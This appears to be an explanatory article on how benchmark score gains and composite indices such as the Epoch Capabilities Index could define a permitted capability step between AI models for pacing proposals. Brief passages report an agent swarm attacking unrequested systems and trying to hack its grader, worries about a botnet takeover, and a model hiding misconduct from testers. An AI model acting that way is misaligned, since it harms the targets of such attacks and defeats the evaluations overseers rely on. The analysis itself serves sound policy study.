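# Benchmark gains and composite capability indices as measures of a permitted step between AI models

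## Why a limit on model steps needs a unit

Benchmark gains and composite capability indices are two ways to measure how much more capable one AI model is than another. Researchers and developers use both to compare models and follow progress. Some people who want to slow AI down would limit how far each new model may improve on an earlier one. Such a limit needs a unit, as a speed limit needs kilometers or miles per hour, and either measure could provide one.

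A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. SWE-bench, for example, which the AI company Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and the model must write a change that fixes the bug. The score gain between two models is the difference between their scores on the same benchmark, in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of four points, although the score has increased by ten percent.

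A composite capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI reports that it has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024.

A generation is one model in a developer's line of successors, but the term is loose, and version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) discusses OpenAI's own figures for the first stage of training. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a much larger one between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit therefore has to specify an earlier model as its baseline. The permitted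 step is the largest capability gain that a new model may show over that baseline.

### The case for small steps

Developers find faults by testing a model and watching what happens when people use it. If the next model is only a little more capable than one already in use, its faults should resemble ones people have already seen, and people should be able to repair the damage. After a large jump, a fault may first appear in a model capable enough for that fault to cause great harm.

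In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives an example of how the harm from a fault depends on capability. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. The incident hurt no one and cost little. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

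Amodei argues for slower progress in general, not for a cap on each step, but one of his points also applies to steps. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone significantly, and studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these faults, so researchers can use extra time well. By the same logic, work on one model helps with its successor only to the extent that the two are alike, and a cap on the step would keep them alike.

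In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that safe development needs, which are progress in safety methods, the ability to track and forecast risk, and the ability to restrain capability. Small steps are a form of restraint that could also help with forecasting, because each forecast would cover a smaller change in capability.

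A cap on the size of each step does not, however, slow progress by itself. A developer limited to two ECI points per model could release a model every month and gain 24 points in a year, well above the recent trend of 14. The rule would also need a minimum interval between models or a limit on the total gain per year.

A harder problem is that companies would go on discovering better training methods while a cap kept them from using the full effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this unused progress an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Someone could leak or steal it, and a company that broke the limit, or saw it relaxed, could catch up very quickly, which is the kind of jump a step limit is meant to prevent. Larsen et al. note that almost every plan for slowing AI has this defect, and consider it fatal only if the later burst of progress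 does more harm than the delay did good. Anthropic also worries that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

The argument also assumes that problems grow gradually with capability, which may not be true. If a new version could hide its misconduct and its predecessor could not, the new version could look safer just when a warning mattered most.

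### From a compute target to a basket of benchmarks

One early proposal would have limited an input to AI development, the computing power (compute) used in training runs. The forum post *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* called on humanity to keep the growth of compute in machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so compute could grow by about 58% a year, or tenfold in five years. The proposal was modeled on the 2°C target of the Paris climate agreement, a single clear number that governments and companies could organize around.

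In the discussion of the target, a reader suggested limiting results instead, by capping the annual percentage rise in average performance on a basket of leading benchmarks. The reader pointed out that AI teams already ranked their models that way, so a record of past progress existed. Another participant compared the basket to the one economists use to measure inflation, and proposed updating its contents to match what people currently use AI for. That participant preferred to keep the legal cap on training compute and have regulators use the basket to decide when to adjust the cap.

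The reason for preferring test results is that they can show gains in a model's capability whatever the source. A cap on training compute misses the gains that better algorithms, fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and tools bring without more training compute.

Nobody knows how large the missed part would become, but some guesses are very large. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses "effective compute", which counts an improvement in method as the increase in scale that would have had the same effect. Its median guess is a gain of six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research at a company going as fast as it can. The 0.2 target would have allowed the same increase in training compute over its whole thirty years.

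A cap based on the basket would give a company a reason to understate its scores, because a high score can lose the company the right to use its model. The basket's proposer saw no incentive to cheat, since researchers like to report high scores and journals could refuse papers that exceeded the limit. But the first reason holds only while high scores bring rewards, and journals can't do anything about a model that its developer keeps private. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures include an internal model well beyond GPT-6.2.

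A cap on known benchmarks also rewards developers for moving into fields that the basket does not cover, a gap that came up in the discussion. The suggested fix was to give each new field a low starting value and let it grow by the same percentage as everything else.

### The proposals of 2026

The idea of slowing AI came back in 2026 as "pacing". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools that deliberate pacing would require. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. By October, the journalist Casey Newton was reporting a push for absolute limits on how smart a model may be (*Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, 2026). The policy writer Anton Leicht complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how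 to implement it (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026).

These ideas mostly concern a ceiling, which a regulator can enforce by knowing only whether a model is above or below a line. A lag similarly requires only a ranking of models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by the forum users elifland and romeo (2026), discusses a rule under which a company may use for AI research only models at most as capable as those it trained some months earlier. To enforce a permitted step, a regulator has to know how far apart two models are in capability.

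In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms, which raw compute does not. A member of METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI models, said on social media that this makes loss a better guide than compute alone (quoted in Mowshowitz).

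Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal composite index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which have roughly equal loss but score 22 points apart.

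Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and also track overall capability after all training, the ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The forum's basket was supposed to capture overall capability after training, and Kaplan's list is the nearest thing to an official successor to it. As 凤凰网 reports it, though, the list includes no figure for how far any of these measures may rise.

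Companies' numerical limits use units other than capability gains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI improving itself, measured in time. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. A proposal from outside the companies, Larsen and Dean's (2026) *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities research, and it models a cap of 15%. The public measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover AI's part in AI research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute, but not capability gains.

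None of these proposals or commitments states a permitted step in benchmark or index points, and apparently no law or company policy does either.

### Four demands on a unit

A unit should represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. Suppose the permitted step is five points. If five points is a small improvement near the bottom of the scale and a large one near the top, the rule is strict for weak models and lax for strong ones, which pose the danger. Loss has a similar problem. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, so nobody can say how much of the remaining distance a given drop covers.

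The number also has to be available in time to act on it. A company can start using a model internally as soon as training ends, so a result that comes months later is too late to inform that decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on July 15, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Benchmarks take less time to run than METR's review of many kinds of evidence, but their tasks can become too easy to measure new models. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks at least 16 hours long, which is near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

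A cap would also give companies, which usually want their scores to look high, a reason to make them look low. Larsen and colleagues illustrate the danger for perplexity with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist, and it may be unclear whether some changes to training count as tricks. The obvious way to lower a benchmark score is to test the model with poor prompts or too little computing time. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in defining which uses of compute a cap should cover. They ask for a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and that reasonable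 experts would apply in the same way.

The last requirement is that the unit should rise when danger rises. Pachocki acknowledges that one weakness of his own proposal is the distance between loss and any evaluation that people can act on. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A poorly chosen unit could also make development more dangerous. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behavior. Benchmarks measure the skills that matter more directly than loss does, but an average over many of them can stay almost flat while the score on one dangerous skill rises steeply.

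## Gains on a single benchmark

The simplest measure of a permitted step is the score gain on one benchmark, with the old and new models tested in the same way. But a regulator would first have to choose how to calculate the gain, and the scores depend on the condition of the test and on how hard the testers try.

### Three ways to express a gain

A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 90% to 95% are both gains of five percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of the model's errors and the second removes half. In the first case, failures fall from 50 tasks in a hundred to 45, and in the second, from 10 to 5. The share of errors removed is the gain in points divided by the difference between 100% and the old score.

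Log-odds offer another way to compare the two. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved.

Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to its log-odds, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds from any starting score. The scale is symmetrical around 50%, where the log-odds are 0, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 90% to 95%.

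The choice between these measures can decide which models a limit stops. Take three imaginary releases:

| Old and new score | Gain in points | Remaining errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 8% | 6 | 6% | 1.45 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

A limit of 8 percentage points would stop only the release that went from 50% to 60%. A limit of 40% on the reduction in remaining errors would stop only the release that reached 95%, and a limit of 1.0 on the gain in log-odds would stop only the release that reached 8%.

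Points are the easiest to explain to a legislature, but they give little weight to changes at either end of the scale. The share of errors removed is very lenient toward weak models, since going from 0% to 30% removes only 30% of the errors. Log-odds are sensitive to a model's first few successes on tasks that its predecessor almost always failed, which is probably what a safety regulator most wants to notice. They are also the most fragile measure, because a score near 0% or 100% depends on a handful of tasks. Equal changes in log-odds are equal steps in capability only if scores follow a particular S-shaped curve as capability grows, an assumption that composite indices also rely on.

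### Floors, ceilings and faulty questions

When a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for both models, no calculation on their scores can show how far apart they are. Epoch AI has published scores for many models on three mathematics tests of very different difficulty. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, its own collection of unpublished research-style problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 0% after rounding. On a set of practice problems for a high-school contest, they scored 4% and 32% respectively. FrontierMath hides this large difference in ability because both models fail nearly every problem, which is known as a floor effect.

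A ceiling effect hides differences between models that score near the top of a benchmark. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and GPT-4o mini scored 91%. But on the contest problems, GPT-4o mini scored 7% and that version of GPT-4 scored 1%.

Floor effects also occur with new and strong models. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. A limit of five percentage points would have allowed a step from solving none of these open problems to solving two or even three. The size of that step in log-odds is undefined, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a task to both the successes and the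 failures, but then the size of the step depends heavily on the correction.

The floor can be above 0% and the ceiling below 100%. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a test with four options per question. Faulty questions lower the highest score an honest test-taker can reach. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, which puts its real ceiling near 93%.

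When faulty questions put the ceiling below 100%, gains measured in errors or log-odds are affected more than gains measured in points. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, a gain of 1.5 points. Measured against 100%, GPT-4.1 removed 13% of GPT-4o's errors. Measured against a ceiling of 93.5%, it removed 31%, and the change in log-odds grows from 0.16 to 0.39. A regulator who did not know about the faulty questions would underestimate the step by more than half by either measure.

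Faulty questions are hard to find by reading them, so Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for them in models' answers. They ranked six models by ability, asked each one every question 20 times, and flagged questions on which the stronger models did worse than the weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They flagged 48% to 58% of the questions on GPQA, a science test, depending on the set of models. On MATH, a mathematics test, they flagged 4% to 8%.

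A flag is a reason to check a question, but it does not prove an error. Some sound questions also add nothing to a measured gain. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, 62% of the questions showed no improvement from the weakest to the strongest of six Qwen3 models, so the whole gain came from the other 38%.

### The saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, became saturated in fourteen months. It began with 50 problems, of which Epoch AI kept 48 private for testing. In July 2025 the best models solved about 5% of them. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is three of the 48 problems, and 0% for most other leading models.

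By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated once Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and lists two more tests that the model saturates.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the difference of more than 90 points can't be read simply as a gain. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI released a revision on June 12, 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, the revision corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Two of those are public, so a score of 97.6% means 40 of the other 41 problems were solved.

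The errors could have had a large effect on earlier scores. If correct answers to those nineteen problems had all been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set, though some of the errors were surely milder than that. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38% on the old version. Nobody can tell how much of the rise from 38% to 97.6% came from better models and how much from a better test without running both models on the same version.

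Epoch AI had already made smaller repairs of this kind. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records problems found in two Tier 4 questions in January 2026. The grader for one question was faulty and had marked correct answers from several models, including GPT-5 Pro, as wrong. The other question had an error in its wording, so Epoch AI reran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10%. A legal limit would need the same corrections and reruns, so the baseline model would have to remain available for testing as long as the limit refers to it.

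A limit on points stops working once a benchmark is saturated. A successor to GPT-6 Astra can gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, so it could be vastly more capable and never break a five-point limit. Log-odds exaggerate gains near the top of the scale, so one additional problem would decide whether the successor broke the limit. The step from 40 problems to all 41 is infinite in log-odds, or about 1.1 with the half-task correction, which is more than five times the step from 50% to 55%.

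Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. MMLU lasted a little longer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and by 2024 all frontier models scored between 88% and 93%, where differences between them could be noise. Lee compares MMLU with Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge from early 2025. The best score on that test rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026.

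A limit based on any of these tests would need a new test within a few years, and a five-point gain on the new test would not be the same step as a five-point gain on the old one. Composite indices exist largely to put old and new benchmarks on one scale.

METR's test of software tasks rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. When too few tasks remain that a model fails, its score becomes more uncertain, rather than bunching up with other models' scores under a maximum. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

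### Elicitation

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, can change a score more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, describes tests of one model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

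At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Its best score, 99.9%, came at a lower effort setting. With the standard harness and low effort it scored 17.5%, more than 80 points below its best.

The better-elicited run, which scored 98.6%, cost about $17,000, while the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,000. More reasoning effort does not always help. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little.

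A regulator who had tested the old model with one harness and the new model with the other could record a gain of 36 points even if the two models were identical. Smaller differences in testing also add up. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, for each FrontierMath problem, because models were increasingly running out. It then retested only some recent, strong models. When Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, three of its 48 answers counted as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing, which could have lowered its score by six points.

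Testing both models "alike" can mean giving them the same harness or giving each the one that suits it best. ARC Prize now reports both results, since a shared minimal harness allows a fair comparison between companies and a tailored one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The tailored result seems the better choice for a safety limit, because users will have those features too. Testers would then have to try every new technique on the baseline model as well, because otherwise the gain would include progress in tools which that model could also have used. A limit on new models would not restrict such progress anyway, since a better harness can raise the capability of a model already on the market.

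### How many questions a test needs

A benchmark score estimates how a model would do on all the questions of that kind that someone might have asked. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate strays by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions the model answers correctly and n is the number of questions. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, this is 7.1 percentage points with 50 questions and 2.2 with 500.

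A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores. If their errors are independent, the gain's standard error is √2 times that of a single score, or about 10 points with 50 questions and 3.2 with 500 when scores are near 50%. By the usual 95% standard, a gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real. That is about 20 points with 50 questions and 6 with 500, or roughly 12 and 4 when scores are near 90%. A regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain from a 50% baseline only if the gain were at least about 28 points with 50 questions or 9 with 500.

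Even a large difference in scores on a small test may not be statistically significant. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, could see 28 of the Tier 4 problems but not the other 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Comparing the models question by question makes smaller gains detectable, because it excludes questions that both solve or both fail, which are no evidence of which model is better. If two models give different results on a fifth of the questions, the smallest detectable gain falls to about 12 points with 50 questions and 4 with 500. The remaining uncertainty comes from the questions on which the models differ. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable engineering problems in one collection and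 Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 solved six that Opus 4.8 missed and missed two that Opus 4.8 solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time.

A rule could define capability as performance on one fixed list of questions. This would remove the uncertainty from sampling questions, but a model can still answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through OpenAI's web application and one with Epoch AI's own software. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each run, but only four of them in both. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise but doesn't make a short list of questions more representative of what the model can do elsewhere.

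### One success or consistent success

If a model solves a task on some tries and fails it on others, a tester can report its average success rate per try, or count the task as solved only if the model succeeds every time. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, shows how much the two scores can differ.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how reliably models do things that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They started from failures that users had shared on social media, sorted the skills involved into narrow categories, and wrote new questions that each test a single skill. Reviewers had to agree that a question was simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The test has 544 questions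 in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variations within each family of questions, those five models' scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the necessary skills. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

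An original question entered the test only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test therefore overrepresents those models' particular weaknesses, including errors they made by bad luck. A successor would probably show some gain even if it were no better, which would complicate using the test to measure steps.

The two kinds of score also give different sizes for the same step. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time gets four answers in a row right 85% of the time. A model that is right 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. A gain of two points on one try is therefore a gain of seven points when the test requires four correct answers in a row.

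The difference is much larger with weaker models. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes seen from satellites, reports how each model did in three tries at each of 226 questions. From GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Sol, the share of questions answered correctly at least once rises by 30 points, the average on a single try by 48 points, and the share answered correctly all three times by 65 points.

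The score a limit should use depends on the danger the limit is meant to contain. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer can usually try again after a failure, and one success is enough. Even the one-try score understates skills of that kind, so a task should count as solved if any of several tries succeeds. When an AI agent works alone for days, a single bad mistake early on can ruin everything that follows, so consistent success is the better guide to when a model can do such work. Measuring consistent success also leaves more room to tell the leading models apart, since their one-try scores have already bunched together near the top of the scale.

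Under a limit on consistency, however, a developer could use up the whole permitted step by making its model more dependable at easy tasks without teaching it anything new. Most users would welcome that improvement. If the limit applied only to single-attempt scores on hard tasks, the developer could make the improvement freely, but the regulator might miss the release at which a model became reliable enough to work without supervision.

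## How a composite capability index is computed

A composite capability index puts old and new benchmarks on one scale by jointly estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams.

### Item response theory

A student who gets 70% on an easy exam may be weaker than one who gets 50% on a hard exam. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that account for this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on who answered which question (or "item") correctly.

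The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each test-taker has one number, ability, and each question has one number, difficulty, on the same scale. The log-odds of a correct answer equal the difference between the two:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the chance of a correct answer.

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. When ability is one unit below difficulty, the chance is 27%.

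The Rasch model assumes that all questions are equally good at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. Real questions differ; strong test-takers may miss an ambiguous question nearly as often as weak ones do. The two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope specific to each question. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the slope is 2, and a 62% chance if it is 0.5.

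Under the Rasch model, two students with the same number of correct answers on the same exam get the same ability estimate. Under the two-parameter model, the estimate also depends on which questions they got right, because a correct answer counts for more on a question with a steeper slope.

### The formula behind the ECI

The ECI adapts the two-parameter model to AI, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method in a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. Their formula is:

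score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and score(m, b) is the share of the benchmark's tasks that the model is expected to solve. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

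The slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small rise in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units of capability a year. That would raise a score from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 94%, close to saturation, on one with a slope of 5. The benchmark with the shallower slope would take longer to saturate, but its scores would differ less between models of similar capability.

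The S-shaped curve is an assumption. Ho and colleagues reasoned that scores should rise in a roughly straight line with capability and flatten smoothly where a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy. Earlier researchers had seen roughly this shape when they plotted scores against training compute or time. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, although a benchmark's real floor and ceiling can lie between those values. Whether equal distances on the capability scale are equal steps also depends on the curve.

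Scores near 50% matter most for a model's result because they give a much more precise estimate of its capability than scores near 0% or 100%. The expected score p rises with capability at a rate of α_b × p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50%. The rate is about a fifth as high at 95% and about a twenty-fifth as high at 99%.

Epoch AI's guide *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. The fit estimates their difficulty from models' overlapping results, so no one at Epoch AI has to set weights by hand. Most older tests therefore contribute very little to a frontier model's index value, which depends mainly on the few benchmarks that are still difficult for it.

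### Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, about one in five. Epoch AI had run five of the benchmarks with a consistent setup, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench coding tasks. Scores on the other 33 came from outside sources, which often used different prompts and tools for different models. When a model had scores from several setups on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. They dropped models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

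The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. There are about five scores for each of these unknowns, and an average of between seven and eight scores per model.

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all of these numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, a method called least squares. Because of the squaring, a prediction that misses by 20 percentage points counts four times as much as one that misses by 10. The calculation takes a few seconds.

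Ho and colleagues also added a penalty that grows with the square of the fitted numbers, to discourage extreme values. Without the penalty, the estimated capability of a model that scored 100% on every benchmark it took could rise without limit, because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so each increase would slightly improve the fit. The estimated difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scored 0% could also rise without limit, for the same reason.

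Another problem is that the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. All these versions therefore fit the data equally well.

Ho and colleagues set the scale by fixing the values for one benchmark, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. They chose WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 is therefore expected to score 50% on WinoGrande. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

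### Comparing models that took different tests

The fit can compare two models that share no benchmark if a third model connects them. Take three imaginary models and two imaginary tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% | not taken |
| Birch | 88% | 27% |
| Cedar | not taken | 50% |

We set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and assume for now that the hard test also has a slope of 1. Ash's score of 73% on the easy test has log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1. Birch's 88% has log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard test, Birch's 27% has log-odds of −1, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Birch's capability, at 3. Cedar solves half of the hard test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, which is 3.

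Cedar is therefore two units more capable than Ash, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that Ash would get 12% on the hard test and Cedar 95% on the easy one.

One connecting model is not enough to find the slope of the hard test. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, Birch's score would put the test's difficulty at 2.5, only half a unit above Birch's capability. Cedar's capability would also be 2.5, and the step from Ash to Cedar would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. Testing a second connecting model could show which slope is right. If that model scored 95% on the easy test, its capability would be 3, and it should score 50% on the hard test if the slope is 1 and 73% if the slope is 2.

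An error in a score that connects two benchmarks also affects the capability estimates of other models. Suppose a faulty grader had lowered Birch's score on the hard test, and the correct score was 38%. Correcting it would reduce the test's estimated difficulty to about 2.5 and lower Cedar's estimated capability, even though Cedar's own score was correct and had not changed. In the real data, many models usually connect two benchmarks, so errors partly cancel out, but the newest and hardest benchmarks have the fewest connections.

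Comparing models that are far apart in capability depends on chains of such connections. GPT-2 and GPT-5 share hardly any useful tests, because a test that challenges GPT-5 is far too hard for GPT-2. Epoch AI keeps old, saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU in the index, which extends its record backward in time. These benchmarks add almost no direct information about today's best models, but they connect early models with later ones that also took harder tests.

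### From capability units to ECI points

Capabilities such as 1.60 and 2.65 are awkward to use, so Epoch AI rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The conversion is a straight line:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues give the one from June 2024 a capability of 1.81 and the one from October 2024 a capability of 1.97. If the June version is the anchor, one unit in their paper equals about 24 ECI points, and if the October version is, about 29. The values of other models change accordingly:

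| Model | Capability in the 2025 paper | ECI with June anchor | ECI with October anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 120 | 113 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 | 119 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129 | 124 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 137 | 134 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141 | 139 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 147 | 146 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

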